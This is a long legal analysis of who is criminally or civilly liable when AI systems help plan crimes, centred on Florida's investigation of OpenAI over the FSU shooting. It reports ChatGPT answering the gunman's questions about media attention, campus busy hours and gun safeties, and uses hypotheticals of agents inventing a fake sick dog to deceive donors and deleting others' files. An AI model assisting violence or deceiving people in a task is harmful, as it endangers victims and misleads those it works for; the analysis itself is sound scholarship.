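English law used to be much harsher towards people who joined one crime and saw that it might lead to another. If two men set out to commit a burglary and one realized that the other might kill someone, the first could be guilty of murder if that happened, even if he had not intended it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the defendant had shouted encouragement from outside a house while his friend stabbed a man to death inside. The UK Supreme Court decided that courts had been wrong to apply the old rule for more than thirty years.

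The court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the existing facts that make it criminal. Foresight that a companion might commit the crime is evidence of that intent, sometimes strong evidence, but a jury doesn't have to infer intent from it. The intent can be conditional, as when robbers hope nobody will resist but mean to use a knife if someone does. So a volunteer who merely suspects that Dana might invent a dog would not automatically be her accomplice, though a jury could consider that suspicion along with the volunteer's other conduct.

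International criminal law, which deals with genocide, war crimes and similar offenses, is also divided over what a helper must intend or know. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Customary law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal and the Special Court for Sierra Leone applied it, requires only knowledge.

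Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows that the government could misuse it but defends it on security grounds, and the government later uses the flags to round up a minority. The officer could be convicted under a rule that requires only knowledge, but might not be if the rule requires purpose. The choice of rule matters less when a group commits the crime, because a separate provision of the statute covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. A company that maintains an AI system for such a group could fall under this provision even if it didn't want the crime to happen.

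### Choosing not to know

The doctrine of wilful blindness lets prosecutors treat a helper who deliberately avoids the truth as having known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The second requirement protects people who are only careless. A volunteer who suspects the dog is fictional and posts the page without asking is reckless. She has a much weaker defense if she starts to open the shelter's medical records, guesses what she will find and closes them. The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on high probability is stricter towards her because it doesn't require any step to avoid the truth.

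MJ Rathbun's operator was probably careless rather than wilfully blind, since nothing shows that they believed an attack on Shambaugh was highly probable when they left the agent to answer comments on its own. Wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so where a court requires purpose, prosecutors still need some evidence that the person wanted the crime to happen.

### Suppliers who serve everyone

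Companies with millions of customers know that some are criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat that general knowledge as participation in their crimes, mostly in civil cases that draw on the criminal law of aiding and abetting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of the ruling in one such case, where Justice Kagan compares two earlier decisions.

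In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

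In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social-media companies for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed. Even if the companies knew about the accounts, they had treated ISIS like their billion other users and had not encouraged or advised it. Failing to remove the accounts was an omission, and omissions rarely count as aid unless the law imposes a duty to act.

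*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) followed the same reasoning. Mexico argued that seven gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels by continuing to supply dealers they knew were breaking the law. The Court accepted that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew about them. But Mexico hadn't identified the dealers, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers and, by Mexico's own account, offered lawful and unlawful dealers the same terms.

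Two rulings from 2026 point the same way, though neither is a criminal case. In the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the internet provider Cox had received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to music piracy. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy in that period. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Court held that Cox was not liable for its users' piracy. Under the Court's reading of copyright law, a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, as shown by actively encouraging infringement or selling a service with no other substantial use. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping other forms of liability for helpers.

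Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, can imagine lawyers citing *Cox* in future disputes over AI systems that nobody intentionally designed to stray. The comparison is limited because an internet provider carries data without reading it, while a chatbot writes a new answer to each user's request. That answer looks much more like advice, which the social-media companies in *Taamneh* had not given anyone. A prosecutor would still have to prove what somebody at the AI company intended.

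In the other ruling, the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs said that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China persecute them for their religion. The Court held that judges can't create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act doesn't cover aiding and abetting. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the case also presented the question of whether a helper must act with purpose or whether knowledge is enough. The Court didn't need to answer that question, so the ruling limits who can sue but leaves open what a helper must intend.

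Criminal prosecutions of suppliers are rarer, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to be less explicit and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of them pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it offered them the same delivery service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial without explaining why, so it is weak authority. Still, the contrast fits *Lauria*, because Backpage's managers had adapted their help to the crime.

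### When the helper is a model

Under these rules, Dana's assistant cannot be her accomplice. The *Model Penal Code* does not count it as a person, and Sheppard argues that software has no stake in a user's crime and no desire for it to succeed. The assistant's help does not reduce Dana's guilt, just as a human accomplice's help would not.

A user-directed plan is the simplest case. If Theo tells an agent to falsely advertise his van as having 60,000 miles on it, and the agent writes and posts the ad, Theo has committed the fraud just as if he had written the ad himself. Lawyers can reach that result by treating the agent as a tool, like a printer, or by using the doctrine of innocent agency. Under that doctrine, a poisoner who hands a nurse a syringe and tells her it contains medicine is guilty of murder if her injection kills the patient.

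Coco prefers to treat the AI system as a tool because it is literally an instrument, rather than a person being used as one. He adds that the choice makes little difference in international law, since the user is a perpetrator either way. The wording could matter more under a domestic statute. The *Model Penal Code*'s version of innocent agency covers causing an "innocent or irresponsible person" to act, and an AI agent is not a person. A court could avoid the problem by treating the user as having acted directly. Federal law also covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves.

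Plans in which the model chooses the means are much harder cases. Suppose Dana had hired a human fundraiser, asked him for $15,000 and heard nothing more until the money arrived. If he had invented Biscuit, he would be guilty of fraud and she would be innocent. If an AI agent does the same thing, she is still innocent of fraud, because she neither intended nor knew of any deception, but there is no human fundraiser to find guilty. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call a harm like this a "hard AI crime" when nobody's criminal conduct is behind it.

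Some courts hold an accomplice responsible for a further crime that was the natural and probable consequence of the one they meant to assist. In its footnotes to *Rosemond*, the Court mentions this rule and cites a leading treatise that rejects it, but takes no position. The rule wouldn't apply to Dana anyway, because Dana had no crime in mind. Coco, discussing a similar international doctrine, adds that someone must commit the unplanned crime, and a machine without legal personality cannot.

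A user may still be guilty of an offense that requires only recklessness. Suppose a user has twice seen an agent delete other people's files and then tells it to free up disk space on a shared server without asking for approval. If the agent deletes a colleague's work, the user may have consciously disregarded a substantial risk of damaging property. The user would then be guilty as a principal for their own decision to run the agent, and nobody would need to attribute a crime to the agent.

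The point about timing in *Rosemond* is useful here too, although the case concerned human confederates. In a chat, the user usually learns about the harmful means while there is plenty of time to stop. Dana could read about the matching donor and publish nothing. Unlike a man who notices a gun in the middle of a drug deal, she faces no danger in backing out. If she publishes anyway, she has adopted the means, whoever proposed them.

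She has no such opportunity if the agent acts overnight. If she wakes up to find the page online, she didn't intend to publish it, but she has to decide what to do next. Taking it down and returning the money would support her account. Emailing the link to more donors would be a new act, done with full knowledge. Doing nothing is harder to classify, because criminal law usually punishes an omission only if the person had a legal duty to act. Coco suggests that someone with a duty to stop an AI system could be guilty for deliberately letting it continue, but it isn't settled which users have that duty.

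When a model proposes a plan, the user's guilt depends on whether they adopted it. Purpose doesn't depend on where an idea came from, so a person who understands a proposed fraud and carries it out has the intent the law requires. In a close human parallel from *Rosemond*, a getaway driver argues for robbing a convenience store, but his friends choose a bank and he drives them there anyway. He is guilty of helping to rob the bank. Similarly, a user who wanted to exaggerate a little but accepted a model's more ambitious lie would be responsible for that lie.

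A user would not normally have an entrapment defense either. In American law, that defense applies when government agents induce a person to commit a crime that the person wasn't already disposed to commit. A private company's chatbot is not a government agent, though one run by the police might be. A judge could still consider a model's persistent encouragement at sentencing, as judges sometimes do when an older friend has drawn a defendant into a crime. A user who triggered the plan by accident and never understood it would have no criminal intent, so the question of mitigation would not arise.

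### Can a user conspire with a model?

Prosecutors can charge conspiracy or solicitation before anyone carries out the planned crime. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and many statutes also require some act towards carrying it out. Solicitation is asking or encouraging another person to commit a crime. Both offenses require a second person, so they fit poorly when a user has plotted only with a chatbot.

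American jurisdictions differ on whether both parties to a conspiracy must really agree. Under the traditional "bilateral" rule they must, so a man who plots only with an undercover police officer has not conspired. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s "unilateral" approach he has, because he agreed even though the officer was pretending. The code still doesn't cover a user who sincerely agrees with a model that has no intentions, because it requires an agreement with another "person" and its definition of that word excludes the model. Its solicitation offense also requires another person.

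The requirement has a reason beyond the wording. Legislators punish conspiracies early partly because people who have promised each other to commit a crime find it harder to back out, and because they can divide the work. A user who changes their mind can abandon a chatbot without letting anyone down. But an AI agent can do several people's work, and sycophantic replies may strengthen a user's resolve. A legislature could decide that these dangers justify a new offense, but it would have to take care not to punish people just for typing dark thoughts into a chatbot.

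If a user has gone far enough towards a crime, prosecutors may be able to charge attempt without proving that anyone else was involved. The *Model Penal Code* defines attempt as taking a substantial step towards a crime with the required intent, and its examples include soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the offense. Telling an AI agent to transfer money out of a stranger's account could therefore be an attempt, even if the agent refuses. Asking a chatbot how someone might do it is much further from the crime and would often be preparation, which is not an attempt, though a specific statute might cover the request. If two people plan the theft together with a model's help, they can conspire with each other, and their shared chat may be the best evidence of the agreement.

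### Could the model itself be guilty?

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues that existing criminal law could apply directly to an AI system. In his view, most offenses require only an act and a mental state such as knowledge or intent. He defines these mental states in terms of receiving information, processing it and pursuing an aim, so a machine could have them without feeling malice or remorse. He also proposes equivalents for human punishments, such as deletion in place of execution and temporary shutdown in place of prison.

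Sheppard, a criminal defense specialist, makes a similar proposal on practical grounds. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's part in a mass shooting, and she doubts that prosecutors could prove the necessary intent against OpenAI or its developers. She suggests allowing prosecution based on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and assists anyway. Her account of how chatbots work relies partly on ChatGPT's description of itself, which is weak evidence because a model's statements about its own workings can be wrong. She leaves open whom the law would punish and how.

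Abbott and Sarch argue against punishing AI, though they take the idea seriously. They argue that punishment could express society's condemnation of a serious harm and might encourage developers to be more careful, and they note that the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own. But they think most of the same benefits could come from less disruptive changes, such as new offenses for negligently designing, testing or operating AI systems, and broader civil liability.

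Coco is more firmly opposed, arguing that AI systems, as people usually conceive of them, lack the awareness that guilt requires and cannot suffer punishment or feel guilty about what they did. He says the dominant position in international law is to keep responsibility with the people behind the machine.

The comparison with corporations is the best argument for punishing AI, but it does not extend to penalties, which would fall on others. A corporation owns property, so it can pay a fine, and its managers can change how it behaves. An AI system owns nothing, so its owner would have to pay any fine. Deleting the system would deprive its developer of a product and its other users of a service. If the system keeps inventing sick dogs, a regulator could order the developer to fix or withdraw it without convicting the software of a crime.

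Recognizing AI guilt could also have the odd effect of making users and developers liable as accomplices or co-conspirators. Several of the doctrines above fail because a model can't commit a crime or be a party to an agreement, and they could apply if the law made it capable of both. Users and developers would still need the required mental state. For example, convicting the assistant of inventing Biscuit would not make Dana an accomplice if she had never read the page.

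## Could an AI company be guilty of a crime its model helped a user plan?

The Florida investigation that prompted Sheppard's proposal to prosecute chatbots targets OpenAI. A court can convict OpenAI, but not ChatGPT, because the law treats a corporation as a person for this purpose. But the accused gunman exchanged messages with OpenAI's software, not its employees, so prosecutors would have to show what the company itself knew or wanted.

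### The shooting and the chat logs

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people near the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports five injured, while Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, reports six. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then an FSU student, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and are seeking the death penalty. According to WTXL, a judge has moved the trial from October 2026 to June 8, 2027, so no jury has yet weighed the evidence.

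That evidence includes more than 200 AI messages. Police1 reports that Ikner had used ChatGPT for homework and relationship advice, and that the conversations turned to violence only days before the shooting. ClickOrlando (2026) quotes some of the later messages from court records, in which Ikner asked how many victims it usually took to get media attention, and then, "What about 3 plus at FSU?" ChatGPT replied that such a shooting would almost certainly receive national coverage. It also answered his questions about how the safety mechanisms on his guns worked, whether school shooters were in maximum-security prisons, and when the student union was busiest. WLRN (2026) reports that, three minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to take the safety off a shotgun, and that the attack began within the hours ChatGPT had given as the busiest.

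Prosecutors and OpenAI describe these replies differently. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on the time, location, gun and ammunition, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a public fact can still help someone commit a crime. In the published excerpts, Ikner named the university and the student union himself, and ChatGPT supplied the hours.

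Accounts also differ on whether ChatGPT showed any caution. Orlando Weekly reports that ChatGPT answered his questions about guns over about two hours without questioning the context, although one reply invited him to tell it more. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) says that ChatGPT twice directed him to a prevention hotline when he asked about suicide.

It is also unclear how much the last reply mattered. Investigators said Ikner used both a shotgun and a handgun, according to ClickOrlando. Campus Alert Archive, a less established source, reports that the shotgun was never fired. If that is right, the instructions about its safety did not cause any deaths, though a court could still treat them as advice to a gunman.

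### The investigation

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, had already opened a civil inquiry when he announced the criminal investigation on April 21, 2026. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for the following records, listed in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*:

- policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others, from March 2024 to April 2026
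- policies and training materials on cooperating with the police and reporting past, present or future crimes, with the dates of any changes
- organization charts naming executives and senior managers on three dates, and a list of ChatGPT employees and their roles
- OpenAI's public statements and media about the shooting

These records could show who was responsible for safety and what the company's rules were. The published list doesn't include any internal record of how OpenAI's safety systems treated Ikner's account before the shooting. Such a record would be the best evidence of what the company knew about him, and prosecutors may have requested it separately.

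OpenAI denies responsibility. It told reporters that it contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account and that it continues to cooperate.

The office later widened the investigation to cover the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Florida also filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, and in late September Uthmeier asked the court in that case to order OpenAI to stop its development work (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). As of early December 2026, there was no public report of criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees.

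Uthmeier said at the outset that he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He was also running for election that November, which gave him a reason to make bold statements before his prosecutors had seen the company's records.

### Would a person have been guilty?

Uthmeier has said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports his reasoning that, under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts is a principal in the first degree.

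This is a fair paraphrase of section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes, which mentions no mental state. But Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was intended to help or encourage the crime, and did help or encourage it. In practice, Florida's rule is therefore close to the purpose requirement in *Peoni* and the *Model Penal Code*. A person who answered the same questions without knowing about the plan would not be guilty of murder.

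Suppose a man called Len works for a company that answers students' questions by text message, and a customer sends him questions like Ikner's. If Len is handling 40 conversations and reads only the latest message in each, he may see nothing suspicious in a question about when a building is busy. He has then helped a murderer without intending to. If he reads the whole exchange, feels uneasy and answers anyway, he may be reckless, but recklessness is not enough to make him a principal to murder. If he realizes that the customer is about to open fire and then explains how the gun works, a jury could easily conclude that he meant to help.

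Uthmeier's comparison is convincing only if the imagined person understood what was happening. Reason argues that the questions need not have alarmed anyone, because people are naturally interested in assassination attempts and most people who think about suicide never attack others. This argument is convincing for each question separately but less so for the final hours. A reader who saw a victim count, a named campus, a working gun and the busiest time discussed in one conversation would have had good reason to worry. Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether that reader would have been sure.

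### How a company gets a guilty mind

OpenAI had no one like Len. The law has mainly used two methods to decide what a company knows or intends, and both start with its employees.

Under the usual federal rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower for most serious crimes, because it requires the board or a senior manager to have authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offense. Neither rule binds Florida's courts, but under both, prosecutors need a human with a guilty mind. If Len knowingly helped the gunman because he wanted to keep a paying customer, his employer could be guilty under the federal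 rule. Nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee knew about Ikner's plan.

The second method pools what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report such withdrawals, and it didn't. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions. It reasoned that large organizations divide up information and should not escape liability just because no single employee has all of it.

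Suppose three of Len's colleagues answer the gunman on different shifts, and each sees only one of his questions, about victims, the gun, or the student union. Under the bank ruling, their employer knows all three facts, but it doesn't follow that it knows about the plan. The facts at the bank added up to a reportable withdrawal whatever the customer wanted, whereas somebody at Len's company would have to infer a purpose from the facts, and nobody did.

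Pooling employees' knowledge also doesn't establish intent. The appeals court required separate proof that the bank had acted wilfully, which the jury could find in its flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who had no contact with one another. A Florida prosecutor using the bank ruling against OpenAI would face both limits, and would also have to explain what duty the company had breached, since the bank's crime was failing to file a report that the law specifically required.

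### Does a company know what its model has processed?

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that rules that base a company's guilt on its employees will stop working as companies replace employees with software. A company could avoid guilt by having a program do what would be a crime if a manager did it. He proposes that the law sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

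Diamantis takes the idea from philosophy of mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he consults it so readily and trusts it so completely. Diamantis argues that a company's algorithms can play the same role in its decisions.

The proposal works best for software that makes the company's own decisions. If a bank's program rejects loan applicants because of their race, it is reasonable to say that the bank rejected them for that reason. The proposal fits ChatGPT's replies to Ikner less well, because OpenAI did not use the conversation to decide anything. If the chatbot was extending anyone's thinking, it was Ikner's. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because he uses it, unlike a diary left unopened in his attic. If storing a message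 were enough for knowledge, every email provider would know about every crime its customers discussed.

A safety filter is more like Otto's notebook. A developer builds it to decide which accounts to block or send to a reviewer, so its results are part of how the company makes decisions. If a filter labels a conversation a probable plan for a shooting, and the company's system is set to ignore that label, one could reasonably argue that the company knew about the danger and chose to continue. The same argument could apply if ChatGPT's reasoning had identified a planned attack before it answered, though recorded reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. Florida has not published any such reasoning or label.

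Whether ChatGPT could connect Ikner's separate conversations is also in dispute. CyberScoop reports that the family of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, alleges that ChatGPT could recall Ikner's earlier conversations, and that together they pointed to a plan that might involve FSU. Reason says nobody has established whether ChatGPT had access to the supposedly alarming conversations during later ones. OpenAI's records could settle whether it had access, but a memory feature that makes old messages available shows only that ChatGPT could have combined them.

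One objection to counting filter results as knowledge is that it would encourage companies to stop looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly answers this, since a company that switched off a filter because it was finding planned attacks would have taken a deliberate step to avoid the truth. But prosecutors would also need to show that the company believed a particular fact was highly probable, which is difficult if it never installed a filter.

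### What OpenAI might have known

The case against OpenAI would depend heavily on whose attention Ikner's messages had reached before the shooting.

| What the company had | What it could prove | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| General awareness that some users plan violence | That the company knew of a risk | Knowledge of this plan, and any intent to help it |
| An automatic flag that nobody read | That the company's software had detected a possible threat | A person who knew, unless a court treats the flag as knowledge |
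| A reviewer who understood the plan and left the account open | Knowledge of a specific crime, and probably recklessness | Proof that the reviewer meant to help |

A company's general awareness that some users are planning crimes is the weakest evidence. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot each day and one in 10 million of them is planning a killing. The company can be practically certain that about 30 of its users are planning killings, but it doesn't know which ones. A car manufacturer is equally certain that people will die in its cars. If this kind of certainty were enough for murder, almost any large company would be guilty. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning about social-media companies in *Taamneh*.

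An unread flag is specific to one account, but it may be weak evidence of a plan. Suppose the company's filter catches 27 of those 30 people and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others. It would flag about 3,000 innocent users a day, so fewer than 1% of flagged accounts would belong to someone planning a killing. The company would therefore not know that any particular flagged user was dangerous. However, if managers knew that the list contained real threats and assigned nobody to read it, they might have been reckless about every one of those threats.

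A human reviewer who understood the plan would change the case most. Prosecutors would then have an employee whose knowledge could count as the company's. They might also identify when someone could have closed the account, as they could with Rosemond and the gun. The reviewer's reasons would matter a great deal. A reviewer who kept the account open because company policy discouraged reports to the police would have made a terrible decision, but would not necessarily have wanted anyone to die. Failing to call the police would be only an omission, whereas letting ChatGPT keep answering the user's questions looks more like continuing to help.

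These distinctions have practical importance for OpenAI, whose staff reportedly discussed whether to alert the police about another user months before a 2026 shooting in British Columbia. Nothing Florida has published shows that anyone at the company read Ikner's messages before the FSU attack. In a civil suit over that attack, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If Ikner sent the most telling messages only in the last few hours before the attack, even a reviewer who checked flagged accounts every day could have been too late.

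### The case for prosecuting

In MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), Uthmeier argues that "AI is not a silent tool" because it answers questions and walks the user through a plan. He is right that this separates OpenAI from the gun manufacturers and internet providers in the Supreme Court's recent cases, because ChatGPT wrote new replies to one person about one campus. He adds that AI picks the hour and chooses the place. If he means this case, he goes too far, because Ikner chose the place.

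Just Security suggests that judges and juries decide whether a company meant to assist a crime by considering how detailed its help was, whether the help mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around them. ChatGPT's replies were detailed, which favors the prosecution. But on these factors OpenAI still looks more like FedEx than Backpage, because students and visitors also ask when a building is busy, gun owners ask about safety catches, and there is no sign that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to attract murderers.

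Prosecutors can also investigate without being sure of a conviction. They can compel a company to produce internal warnings that outsiders would never see, and the threat of a trial may persuade it to change its practices. UPS, for example, paid $40 million to settle allegations like those that FedEx fought and beat. This is a good reason to investigate OpenAI but not to charge it with murder, since a settlement reached under that pressure wouldn't show that anyone had intended a killing.

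OpenAI might also raise a defense under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. The defense could apply to a state prosecution because Section 230's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. But OpenAI would have to argue that somebody else provided the content, which is difficult when ChatGPT wrote the replies.

### Recklessness and new offenses

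When Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", he was combining different kinds of fault. A murder charge against an accomplice does not depend on what the accomplice should have done, but a charge based on recklessness or negligence may better fit a company that designed its chatbot badly.

Florida's manslaughter law already provides one possible charge. It covers causing a death by "culpable negligence", which the state's courts treat as close to recklessness. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the gunman's free and deliberate act caused the deaths. Prosecutors would also need evidence that the company had ignored a specific danger.

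Three cases described by Just Security show how much that evidence matters. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. They argued that executives had known about a dangerous flaw and left it unfixed to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In California, however, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her two dogs killed a neighbor. She had received repeated warnings, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted she wasn't strong enough to control the dogs.

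An AI company's own tests might provide evidence like that against Knoller. Suppose that before a release, testers pose as 100 users who mention a planned shooting and then ask practical questions, and the model helps 40 of them. Engineers offer a change that would reduce this to two, but managers reject it because it would delay the release by a week. If a real user then mentions a shooting and gets the same kind of help, the managers have consciously ignored a serious risk they could easily have reduced. If they had made the change and this was one of the rare cases where it failed, they would have a good defense. Even if they rejected the change, prosecutors would have to show that it would probably have worked in the real conversation. In the published excerpts, Ikner never says outright that he plans to attack anyone, so a change tested on users who announce their plans might not have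 stopped him.

In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a new offense for companies. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, if an AI product participates in a crime, its owner, its distributor or a company that controls it could be liable. The offense would mainly target companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Perry reports that nobody had drafted the bill, and the legislature won't consider one before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

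The central gap in the proposal is the mental state required for guilt. If the product only has to "participate" in a crime, a company could be guilty even if the user lied convincingly and the company had every reasonable safeguard in place. That would impose strict liability for some of the worst crimes, and a company could protect itself only by refusing many innocent questions. A fairer offense would require that the company consciously ignored a serious, known failure in its product. It would also distinguish the developer from a shop or app store that distributes the product but can't change its safety settings. Florida couldn't apply a new offense to the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

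### The case for leaving it to civil law

In a civil court, victims' families could win by showing that OpenAI had probably designed ChatGPT carelessly, even if no one there knew about Ikner. Criminal punishment would add public condemnation, but as Uthmeier acknowledged, a state can't imprison a company. Shareholders would bear the cost of a fine, and suspending the service would mostly affect customers who had done nothing wrong.

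*Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) adds that judges have long been reluctant to impose duties that would make companies monitor everything their users say. The threat of a murder charge would give a developer a strong incentive to report anyone who asked an awkward question, including novelists and frightened students. Civil courts can also define reasonable care case by case, whereas people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids.

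The main weakness of relying on civil law is that a very rich company may treat damages as a cost of doing business. It might also settle and keep the most damaging documents private. If managers had understood that their product was helping people plan murders and released it unchanged, most people would think a payment was inadequate.

The two approaches can work together. Ramsden and Loring point to a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta civilly liable after seeing evidence that the company kept its design choices despite repeated warnings about harm to children. They think Florida's subpoena seeks similar evidence from OpenAI. Florida sets no time limit on prosecuting a felony that results in death, so prosecutors could wait to see whether the civil suits reveal that a reviewer understood Ikner's messages or a manager rejected a fix.

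## Who pays when a jointly made plan harms someone?

The gunman at Florida State University killed Tiru Chabba, a food-service executive who was on campus for work. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI. She must convince a jury that OpenAI more likely than not breached a duty to people like her husband, and that the breach helped cause his death, but she doesn't have to prove intent.

### Claims that don't require purpose

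Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other things. Negligence is about conduct, so the jury asks whether OpenAI took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *Peoni* opinion on accomplices, also gave the best-known formula for reasonable care, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

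cost of the precaution < probability of the harm it would prevent × size of the loss

Suppose a chatbot company's filter flags 3,000 conversations a day, and a person needs 20 minutes to review each one. The reviews take 1,000 hours a day, which costs about $18 million a year at $50 an hour. If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, the reviews are worth the money if they prevent two deaths a year. But strangers would read more than a million private conversations a year, nearly all of them innocent. A jury would have to decide how much that matters without help from the formula.

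A claim of defective design is about the product. A product is defective under one test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under another if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Joshi relies on both tests and lists designs she considers safer, such as classifying users' intentions, tracking warning signs across conversations and sending dangerous conversations to human reviewers. Lawyers call this kind of claim strict liability, but weighing a design's risks against its benefits is close to asking whether the designer was careful.

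The claim also requires a product, and Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. Joshi argues that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product and distributes uniform copies to the mass market. However, the responses she complains about were written for one user, even if the copies are uniform.

Joshi's failure-to-warn claim looks weaker. Warnings help people who don't know about a danger, but a man planning a shooting already knows about it. She argues that warnings would have helped bystanders, the police and OpenAI notice the danger sooner, but a notice on the gunman's screen would not have reached Chabba. Whether OpenAI should have alerted the police is a separate question.

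The nearest civil equivalent to complicity is section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. As Yao describes it, a helper can be liable in three situations:

- The helper acts with the wrongdoer as part of a common design.
- The helper knowingly gives substantial assistance or encouragement to someone else's breach of duty.
- The helper substantially assists a harmful result while breaching a separate duty of their own.

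A common design requires some kind of agreement, and knowing assistance requires knowledge, so both raise the same difficulties that prosecutors face. The last situation is the most useful against an AI company because the company's own carelessness can be enough, though the victim must still show that the company owed them a duty.

Civil liability can extend further than a helper's criminal guilt. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a murder her partner committed when a man surprised him during a burglary. She had kept records and typed letters for his trade in stolen goods but was not at the scene. The court inferred that she knew he was committing property crimes and held that violence was a foreseeable result. An AI assistant could easily do the same paperwork, but a court would still need to find a person or company with similar knowledge.

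### When a crime comes between the reply and the harm

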